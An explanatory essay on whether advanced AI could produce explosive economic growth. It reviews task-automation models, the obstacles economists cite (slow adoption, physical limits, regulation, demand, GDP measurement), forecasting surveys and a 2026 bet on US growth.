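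Coey suggests that inventors will aim at the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in fixed proportions, but in reality a task that holds back the whole economy offers an enormous reward to anyone who automates it. That reward has been growing. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, each percent of tasks left to people earned about 1 percent of business income in 1950 and 3 percent in 2023. Yet the automation rate has fallen slightly since 2000. A large reward may not be enough. Self-driving cars, for example, are still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's research agency held its 2005 race for them. However, the automation rate in software rose substantially over the period studied, so a change in technology can change the pace of automation.

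Coey also proposes treating AI systems as digital workers, a third input alongside people and ordinary machines. Investment could add digital workers as fast as the economy could afford them, which would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. However, the original model already lets investment add machines that can completely replace people at the tasks they can do. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do far more tasks or improved much faster, so this reply also depends on the automation rate. Coey would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas to allow for AI that improves itself, as several models in the previous section do.

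Another objection is that people and machines do some tasks together. The model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, so better software never makes people better at the tasks they still do. If AI helped teachers and electricians instead of replacing them, it would strengthen the weak links. Past machines seem to have done little of this, since Jones and Tonetti find almost no improvement in people at their own tasks. But if the automation rate is halved, people and other sources could account for as much as 1.1 percent growth a year, so this evidence depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimate of that rate.

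Both critics doubt that past numbers will hold. Coey expects AI to help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would raise φ and λ. McCluskey points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for general-purpose AI to have had much effect. This is a fair criticism of any forecast from those data, but it doesn't show how much has changed. We can use the earlier formula to calculate how fast automation would have to be for growth to speed up. With σ at 0.3 and enough machines, growth of 10 percent a year requires an automation rate of 7 percent, and growth of 30 percent requires 21 percent, compared with 1.7 percent since 1950.

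McCluskey expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040. He thinks that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and that σ will then hardly matter because the remaining weak links will be inputs such as energy, not human work. To go from doing 81 percent of tasks in 2023 to 99 percent in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, roughly twenty times the historical rate.

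His main evidence is METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, a trend he believes will carry over to physical work. He also cites robots that have learned dexterous movements from data, and argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. The evidence is much stronger for cognitive work than for robots. But by Jones and Tonetti's formula, perfect machines for cognitive work alone would raise output by only about a fifth, or by half if all the replaced workers found equally productive physical jobs. A forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 therefore depends on robots as well, unless σ is well above 0.3.

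## What else could hold growth down?

Machines that could do all human work would still need energy, materials, customers and legal permission. The fifth premise is that none of these would keep growth low. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons growth might stay low and consider each unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century if AI can do nearly all human work. Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth and doubt that all five will hold in the next 10 to 15 years.

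These conclusions cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moll and Imas take no position on 2080 or 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only 33 to 66 percent, even if such AI arrives.

| Obstacle | Chance that it blocks explosive growth (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Related assumption (Moll and Imas) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow automation | 10–33% | Automation is fast and economy-wide |
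| Inputs that people cannot scale up, such as land | 10–33% | No physical input is scarce |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% | |
| Regulation | 10–33% | |
| AI that does not reliably do what its users intend | 10–33% | No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy value |
| Preference for human work | 1–10% | People keep spending heavily on what machines produce |
| Too few buyers or too little investment | | Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it |
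| Output statistics that miss the gains | 10–33% | |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% | AI automates research, and technology explodes |
| The record of earlier technologies | 1–10% | |

Moll and Imas require all five conditions, but the theory needs fewer, since cheap enough machine workers could produce explosive growth without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in response to the comparison with earlier technologies that none of them turned labour into an input that can be accumulated.

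### Slow adoption

New technologies have usually taken decades to raise productivity noticeably.

| Technology | Early milestone | Large productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1850 | About 80 years |
| Electricity in American factories | Thomas Edison's New York power station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers in American business | First commercial machines, early 1950s | 1995 to 2004 | About 45 years |

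The economic historian Paul David studied why electricity took so long to raise factory productivity. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through a system of shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work, often in a new building. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in the early 1920s.

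Growth could be held down because reorganising a firm around AI is much harder than using it. AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet did at comparable stages, partly because people can use it on computers they already own. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

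AI has had little visible effect on official productivity figures so far. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That is no better than the average since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, which is 2.2 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), economists at the Federal Reserve also conclude that the improvement mostly began before generative AI.

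Growth was stronger in the third quarter alone, when productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, meaning the growth if that pace lasted a year. Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth varies too much between quarters for one quarter to establish a trend, and part of the growth in output comes from building data centres, which is separate from any gain from using AI.

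Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how much building data centres adds to US GDP. Americans are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three quarters of the excess was imported equipment, which does not count as American output. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total since mid-2024, or 0.6 percent including the effect of higher share prices on spending. Furman thinks the use of AI has also begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable.

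Forecasts of the gains from use often start with a simple formula, which Daron Acemoglu applied to AI in 2024:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × fraction worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu's inputs give a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but read the evidence differently. Their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The right-hand column shows one set of inputs that would produce this median.

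| Input | Acemoglu | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Fraction worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Each of the first three inputs is at most three times as high in the right-hand column, but together they make the gain almost ten times as large. The formula still cannot produce explosive growth. With those three inputs at 100 percent, it gives a gain of 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year for a decade. It leaves out the growth of a machine workforce and any speed-up in research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists the automation of innovation as one of the main differences between Acemoglu's estimate and scenarios in which growth reaches 18 percent. Acemoglu's low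 figure is therefore a reasonable warning about the first decade of adoption, but it is little help in predicting an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if automation is slow, the fastest growth would come at the end. If machines take over 1 percent of today's human tasks every year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one third, output grows by about 1.5 percent in the first year. Growth reaches 3 percent when half the tasks remain, 17 percent when a tenth remain, and more than 30 percent when 6 percent remain, which would take 94 years.

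They expect the whole process to take 30 to 40 years at most, because automating everything probably doesn't require vastly more computing than the amount that first makes AI economically important. The length matters because a 10,000-fold increase in output amounts to growth of 30 percent a year over 35 years, but only 12 percent a year over 80.

Growth also depends on the pattern of automation. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy describes a scenario in which growth stays steady because machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks instead of a constant number. Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are closer to this scenario.

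Besiroglu replies that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and required expensive changes elsewhere. AI that could do everything a person can do might take over many tasks at once, with fewer such changes. This is plausible for AI that could simply replace a worker, but today's systems still require firms to reorganise. Slow adoption would mostly delay explosive growth, and would prevent it only if the last tasks took so many decades to automate that the gains were always spread out over time.

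### Energy, materials and time

World output has recently grown by about 3.5 percent a year, and another century at that rate would make it about 30 times as large. The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that producing that much would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. People would have to produce things very differently. If output grew by 30 percent a year, they would have 13 years to make that change instead of a century.

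The ultimate limits on energy and land are further away. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, humanity uses about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If energy and land use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30 percent a year would fill the land in 16 years and require all the sunlight in 26. Such limits could end explosive growth within a generation, but they would not stop it from starting. Output can also grow without using more energy. American output rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2023 while energy use fell slightly.

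The speed of construction is a tighter constraint. These are some of the fastest expansions on record:

| Expansion | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| China's economy | Three decades from 1978 | Almost 10% |
| China's economy, best years | Single years | About 15% |
| American economy in wartime | 1941 to 1943 | 17 to 19% |
| World solar power capacity | 2010 to 2023 | About 32% |
| American military aircraft production | 1940 to 1944 | About 100% |

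Single industries have grown by more than 30 percent a year, but they could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do. Even the American wartime boom began with millions of unemployed people, and much of the extra output was weapons for the government.

Data centres are now competing with other projects in the same way. Furman reports that construction of other non-residential buildings, apart from power projects, fell by 13 percent in a year, and construction of factories by 22 percent. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker 2026) describes widespread reports of businesses that cannot find construction workers. Prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. If prices kept rising like this, they would undermine forecasts that depend on cheap machine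 workers. But shortages often ease as producers expand, and memory chips, unlike land, can be made in larger quantities.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth of 30 percent is only twice China's best rate and that AI would help with construction. But China reached its best rate only briefly and could copy factories that existed elsewhere. Robots could relieve a shortage of builders, but the robots would have to be built first.

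History also allows a rough estimate of the chance of an unidentified obstacle. After the farming era, growth rates rose about 30-fold before slow population growth became a bottleneck. A statistical rule applied to this one case gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu lower the figure because they find the specific bottlenecks proposed so far unconvincing. One past bottleneck is too little evidence for a precise number, but it is a good reason not to assume that the known obstacles are the only ones.

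Clancy suggests rare earth metals as a possible bottleneck. Besiroglu answers that a material can limit growth only if it is essential, has no substitute even with much better technology, and is so scarce that people could not produce, say, ten times as much. Few materials have met all three conditions. Japan cut off most of America's natural rubber in 1942, for example, and American factories raised synthetic rubber production from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and they may not know how to make a substitute for the next material that runs short.

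Clancy's point about time is harder to answer. Crops need a season to grow, diseases take years to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can test it. A machine may also have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the data comes from doing the work. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for results. Instant thinking would make the project five times as fast, but more intelligence would speed it up further only if it shortened the waiting.

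Besiroglu thinks researchers could speed up experimentation by launching a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, choosing more informative experiments, and replacing some tests with simulations. Clancy considers these ideas speculative. Parallel tests clearly help when researchers can list the options in advance, but they help much less when each result determines what to try next. Physical limits and waiting times would therefore mainly lower the peak growth rate and shorten the time it lasts. They could keep growth below 30 percent but still let it rise well above today's rate.

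### Regulation and distrust

Governments have sometimes held back productive technologies for decades. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, although rising costs had already put off many buyers. Besiroglu also mentions human genetic modification and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. But countries can choose differently, as France did when it built dozens of reactors in the same era and came to rely on them for most of its electricity.

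Britain's attempts to control the machines of the industrial revolution were less successful. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned the export of key machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu see this as evidence that restrictions fail when the economic gains are large. But Britain wanted to keep the machines for itself, not to stop people using them. A better test of public resistance came when English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. Parliament sided with the manufacturers and made machine-breaking punishable by death.

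Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. They argue that countries would restrain AI only imperfectly because they would be competing for its military and economic advantages. The comparison supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test, so imperfect control can still slow a technology greatly.

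They also argue that falling costs would make rules hard to enforce. In the debate, Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10,000 ten years later. But a machine workforce large enough to transform a country's economy would still need large, visible data centres. And a government could enforce rules on who may practise medicine or build a power station without searching for hidden computers.

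Clancy expects ordinary rules to matter most, such as planning permission for builders, clinical trials for drug companies and licences for many professions. He thinks governments will eventually adapt these rules to AI, but slowly. Besiroglu answers that the enormous potential gains would create pressure to remove or avoid the rules. He also worries that workers would lose political influence once their labour lost its value, leaving the owners of AI to shape the rules.

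People may also keep AI out of some work because they do not trust it. A system that invents facts needs someone to check its output, and a firm may not want to let an unreliable system make decisions. Moll and Imas add that AI-driven cyber incidents could destroy economic value directly.

Whether the cause is law or distrust, the effect depends on how much work remains human. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the total gain if machines do the rest in virtually unlimited amounts and people move to the tasks that remain:

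output is multiplied by (1 / share of tasks kept human)^(1 / (1 − σ))

The table uses a σ of one third, which they consider pessimistic but which is close to the values Jones and Tonetti use.

| Share of tasks kept human | Total gain | Growth per year if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times | 57% | 16% |
| 10% | 32 times | 41% | 12% |
| 25% | 8 times | 23% | 7% |
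| 50% | 2.8 times | 11% | 4% |

With people still doing a quarter of tasks, growth would average 30 percent a year only if the transition took less than eight years. The gains also depend on a vast supply of machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so developers would need far more or far better chips.

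Rules in one country would probably only delay explosive growth, because other countries could go ahead and increase the pressure on it to follow. Lasting rules in all the major economies could prevent explosive growth, but their governments would have to agree to give up a very large gain for decades.

### Would people buy the output?

If machines replaced most workers, many people would lose the wages they now spend. The Tribune reports that labour's share of American business output outside farming fell to 53 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Yet consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2 percent in the same quarter, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Baker attributes much of the strength in spending to rising share prices, which could fall.

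A shortage of demand could delay rapid growth by several years, but it would need repeated policy failures to last for decades. Selling output creates income for someone, even if that person owns machines instead of working. Owners could spend that income or invest it in more machines, so a lower share for workers does not by itself leave output unsold. But owners may prefer to hold money or safe assets when they are uncertain about the future, and demand can then fall short. In the Great Depression, American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, although the country had not lost its factories or its knowledge. Governments can respond by spending more, cutting taxes or lowering interest rates.

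Limited demand is a more lasting problem. Clancy expects explosive progress in some industries, but if people did not want much more of what those industries make, Baumol's cost disease would shrink their share of GDP. People have only so many hours in a day to watch films, for example. Some work also brings no overall gain however much AI improves it. Two rival advertisers with better AI may cancel out each other's efforts.

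People may also value human work for its own sake. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement. Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects human involvement to remain scarce when automation has made many other things plentiful. Some evidence of this preference already exists. Fans still watch people play chess, though computers play better, and audiences pay for live concerts despite having excellent recordings.

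Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a preference for human work would hold down output, but they expect it to affect only 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. They also think consumers substitute between goods fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7. By their formula, output could still rise 2,000- to 20,000-fold. With a σ of one third, it would rise 32- to 89-fold, which would still be enough for a decade of explosive growth if it came quickly. A preference for human work would thus lower the eventual level of output and slow long-run growth, but it would be unlikely to prevent a burst of explosive growth unless it covered far more of the economy.

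### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts goods and services mostly at the prices people pay for them, so it misses much of the value of a free encyclopedia or search engine. The omission appears small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points to annual US growth between 1995 and 2014. Other methods give larger figures, but still only a few tenths of a point.

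Quality is harder to measure. To calculate real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. Suppose a software firm adds an AI assistant and doubles its subscription price. If statisticians treat the change as a pure price rise, real output stays the same. If they decide the product is now twice as good, real output doubles. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen recently, possibly in part because of new AI features. Such decisions can affect headline growth figures. BEA raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, and The Rio Times attributes the revision largely to new software prices.

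Erdil and Besiroglu are reassured by studies showing that later revisions to GDP are not consistently up or down. But these studies compare early estimates with later ones that use much the same definitions, so they cannot detect benefits that both estimates leave out.

Forecasts from ancient history also face a problem with how GDP is measured. In a Malthusian economy, the food that extra people ate counted as output. But the electricity an AI company buys to run machine workers is a cost of production, which GDP excludes to avoid counting the same value twice. A growing population of machines therefore raises GDP only if it produces more for people to consume or more equipment to invest in. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that there is plenty of room for such growth, since raising everyone in a typical country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times without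 any new technology.

Measurement problems would lower the peak growth rate recorded in GDP statistics without slowing the underlying change. A forecast of 30 percent GDP growth could be wrong even if AI cured diseases, strengthened armies and filled deserts with solar panels. Anyone mainly interested in such changes would benefit from also forecasting energy use or chip production.

### How the obstacles combine

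Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than a single obstacle to hold growth down, with materials limiting one industry, regulation another and slow experiments a third. In his debate with Besiroglu, he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that growth would run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade if AI could do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu begins at 65 percent and ends by calling anything from 25 to 75 percent reasonable.

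Obstacles that are each unlikely to block explosive growth can together pose a large risk to it. Erdil and Besiroglu give a range of probabilities for each of nine obstacles. If the obstacles were independent, these ranges would imply a 9 to 57 percent chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. The midpoints give about 24 percent, which is below Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate of 33 to 66 percent.

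They justify the higher estimate by arguing that the obstacles are related. AI good enough to design substitutes for scarce materials would probably also design better experiments and create stronger economic pressure to relax regulations. Clancy points out that if AI turned out to be less powerful than Besiroglu expects, it would solve fewer technical problems and also give governments less reason to change their rules.

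## How far should history move a forecast?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance of explosive growth by judging one obstacle after another. A forecaster can also set the details aside and ask what usually happened in similar cases, an approach called the outside view. For example, someone planning a new kitchen may predict the finish date better from how long other people's kitchens took than from adding up the time for each job. The similar cases are called a reference class, and the forecast depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks.

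### What counts as a similar case?

Davidson compares two reference classes, the steady 2 percent growth of the richest countries over the past 150 years and the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years. Hanson's growth modes provide a third, made up of two or three past jumps in the growth rate.

The past 150 years have the best statistics, and people already had markets, schools and laboratories like today's. But no machine could do all human work, so this period can't show what would happen if one could. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output led to extra people, which is closer to an economy that builds its own workers, though much of that record is guesswork. The past jumps in growth are the most direct evidence that growth can change abruptly, but there are too few of them to show how often this happens.

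Even a long steady record leaves room for a surprise. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for the chance of an event that has not happened yet. If growth has been steady for n years, the chance of a break in the next m years is:

m / (n + m + 1)

After 150 years of steady growth, the formula gives a chance of 24/175, or about 14 percent, that the trend breaks in the 24 years until 2050. The break could just as well be a slowdown, and most speedups would fall far short of 30 percent annual growth.

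### Why Roodman's dates may be too early

In Roodman's model, the median date for growth to reach 30 percent a year is 2043. Davidson, who examined the model while working with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, thinks this is too early even for someone who trusts the outside view.

One reason is that the model implies growth of about 7 percent in 2020, compared with about 2 percent in the richest countries. The growth rate has to double 1.8 times to get from 2 to 7 percent, and another 1.8 times to reach 24 percent. Measured in doublings, the model therefore starts halfway from 2 to 24 percent. It also skips the slower half, because on an accelerating curve each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the last.

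The shortcut from Roodman's equation shows how much this matters. If g is the current growth rate and B the scale exponent, then:

years until 30 percent growth = (1 / B) × (1 / g − 1 / 0.30)

The table compares the dates this formula gives when B is 0.55 with the dates Davidson found when he adjusted the full model to start from lower growth.

| Growth in 2020 | Simple formula | Median date in the full model |
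|---|---|---|
| 7% (Roodman's model) | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (recent world average) | 2066 | About 2075 |
| 2% (richest countries) | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Davidson gives the adjusted versions more weight than the original when forecasting the next few decades. He doesn't claim that they are better models, since growth may have been unusually slow in recent decades.

His more basic objection is that Roodman's curve depends on more output still leading to more people. AI might restore that link, but the curve can't be used to predict when, because it includes no break in the link. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that advanced AI must arrive by the date the curve gives for explosive growth. Anyone who had reasoned this way in recent decades would have seen that date move later and later.

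The new feedback loop could also run at a very different speed from the old one. People can copy an AI system almost instantly, but running it may take more or fewer resources than supporting a person, and its owners may not let it do some tasks. Davidson still thinks Roodman's model is useful as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically.

### Combining the models

A forecaster who isn't sure which model is right can give each one a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right guide. The overall chance of explosive growth is then:

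chance = (weight of steady model × its chance) + (weight of accelerating model × its chance) + (weight of jump model × its chance)

The numbers here are illustrative and are not the researchers' estimates. Suppose the chance of explosive growth by 2050 is zero under the steady model. Under the accelerating model, suppose it is 75 percent with Roodman's original dates, or 10 percent if the model starts from the growth rate actually observed. For the jump model, world output has had two jumps in 15 or 16 doublings and should double roughly once more by 2050, which implies about a 12 percent chance of another jump by then. The example uses 10 percent because a jump might begin before 2050 without growth reaching 30 percent by that date.

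Weights of 60, 20 and 20 percent and Roodman's original dates give 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 10, or 17 percent.

| Weight on steady growth | Weight on acceleration | Weight on jumps | Chance by 2050, original dates | Chance by 2050, adjusted dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 47% | 8% |

With the original dates, the answer ranges from 4 to 47 percent depending on the weights, but with the adjusted dates it is at most 10 percent under any weights. So in this example, the choice of starting growth rate matters at least as much as the choice between the models.

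The weights should also reflect how well each model has predicted growth. A forecaster might begin with equal weights on the steady and accelerating models, then judge that the growth since 1960 was four times as likely under the steady one. The weights should then become 80 percent for the steady model and 20 percent for the accelerating one.

None of these models includes AI. A forecaster who expects AI to cause the change can instead multiply the chance that AI able to do nearly all human work arrives within the forecast period by the chance that growth explodes once it arrives. If the first chance were 50 percent, the odds Clancy and Besiroglu gave at the start of their debate would imply an overall chance of 5 to 10 percent for Clancy and about 33 percent for Besiroglu. Economic history bears mainly on the second chance, while trends in AI are a much better guide to the first.

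### Who has the burden of proof?

People often treat steady growth as the default. On this view, a forecast of explosive growth needs very strong evidence, because such growth would break a pattern that held through the introduction of electricity, antibiotics and computers.

Karnofsky rejects this in his Cold Takes post. He points out that the modern era is far shorter than earlier eras and has had much faster growth. He thinks another great change should not face an especially high burden of proof, because growth has changed enormously before, whether smoothly or in jumps.

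How brief the industrial era looks depends on the unit of measurement. The years since 1820 make up less than 2 percent of the time since 10,000 BCE. But in Roodman's figures, they account for between six and seven of the 15 or 16 doublings in world output, or more than 40 percent. Someone who thinks change comes from economic activity and not from the passing of time therefore has less reason to dismiss the industrial era as a brief exception.

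Karnofsky's argument works best against the claim that explosive growth is too strange to consider. It doesn't show that such growth is likely, and it is little help in predicting when it might happen. Growth rates have changed only a few times in thousands of years, so a forecast of 15 percent growth within seven years needs much stronger evidence than the claim that growth might explode at some point this century.

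### How forecasters divide

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 AI experts forecast the long-run effects of technology. Among other things, they estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The economist Matt Clancy describes the tournament in his Asterisk essay *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

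The median superforecaster began at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments. The organisers rewarded clear explanations and offered prizes for predicting the other group's answers, which should have encouraged participants to understand the opposing case. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

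The participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they may have been too busy to engage properly. The institute therefore recruited 22 people with opposing views of AI for a follow-up study. Over two months, each spent 20 to 80 hours on the disagreement and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either. But the follow-up was mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about disagreements over growth.

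A newer survey separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for forecasts of American growth overall, and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
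- **Moderate progress:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms would use it. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

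The table shows the median forecasts for average annual growth between 2045 and 2049. It combines the AI industry and AI policy groups, as the researchers do. The last column runs from the median low forecast, with a 10 percent chance of growth being lower, to the median high forecast, with a 10 percent chance of growth being higher.

| Group | People | Overall forecast | Under rapid progress | Range under rapid progress |
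|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

Even the AI experts' median forecast is far below explosive growth. Economists most often explained their low forecasts by saying that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

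Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Differences between the scenarios explain only 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Cunningham, by contrast, had argued that forecasters disagree mostly about how capable AI will become.

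This finding has limits. The researchers capped growth forecasts at 10 percent when they measured disagreement, to stop extreme answers from dominating, although some experts expected much more. The cap makes sense for ordinary forecasts, but it removes most of the difference between forecasts of 10 and 30 percent growth. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but people willing to spend that long on the survey may still have had unusual views.

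### Do the camps start from different beliefs?

Clancy has debated explosive growth for years and thinks neither side persuades the other because the arguments on both sides are weak. Weak evidence changes people's beliefs only a little, so they end up close to where they began. In his view, their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it directly about AI. His example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth either explodes or continues much as before, depending on the assumptions.

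Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how this could happen. It multiplies the existing odds of explosive growth by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely that evidence would be if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. The table starts from the tournament's final forecasts.

| Strength of evidence | Someone who starts at 2.5% | Someone who starts at 25% |
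|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 50% |
| 30 | 43% | 91% |
| 300 | 88% | 99% |

Evidence with a strength of 3 should make both people more confident, but it widens the gap between them from 22.5 to 43 percentage points. Only very strong evidence brings them close together. Two reasonable people could therefore read the same papers and still disagree.

Clancy's explanation fits the tournament well, but it is hard to test. As he acknowledges, saying that an argument was weak because it failed to persuade anyone is close to a tautology. The 2026 survey partly supports his explanation. Under the same rapid scenario, AI experts expect faster growth than economists do, so they must differ about something besides the pace of AI progress. But the survey also found more disagreement within groups than between them, so if starting beliefs are responsible, they must vary within professions too.

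Experience with AI itself may matter more than Clancy thinks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic. About 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of staff. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect more unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

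This suggests that the groups differ mainly in what they have seen AI do and what they expect it to do next. The results for growth are less informative, because the researchers calculated them by putting everybody's answers into Anthropic's economic model. Using one model leaves out any disagreement about how AI affects growth, which Karger and colleagues found to matter most. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median answers imply American growth of 5.4 percent in 2030 for the public and 17.1 percent for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the gap.

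Moll and Imas agree that experience matters but think it misleads people in the AI industry, who see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will follow. Fortune reports that Moll compares this to Germany's 2022 gas crisis, when industry insiders also extrapolated from their own industries to the whole economy. Moll and Imas add that some people may believe what suits them, or be too impressed by the elegant mathematics of growth models.

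In a talk summarised in *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu instead argues that economists tend to study what happens when existing technology becomes cheaper and more widespread, and so overlook entirely new abilities. Coey attributes the disagreement to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth.

These explanations are compatible with Clancy's. A person who has watched many technologies spread slowly will expect AI to do the same, while someone who has watched AI take over much of their own work may not. But the explanations differ on what would change people's minds. Better AI should reduce a disagreement about AI's abilities, but it may not be enough to reduce one about the economy. Moll and Imas already accept that an explosion in capabilities is happening, yet their baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent.

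### A bet on growth through 2033

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Moll and Andrew Ho that American output per person would rise by at least 15 percent within a year at some point before the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000.

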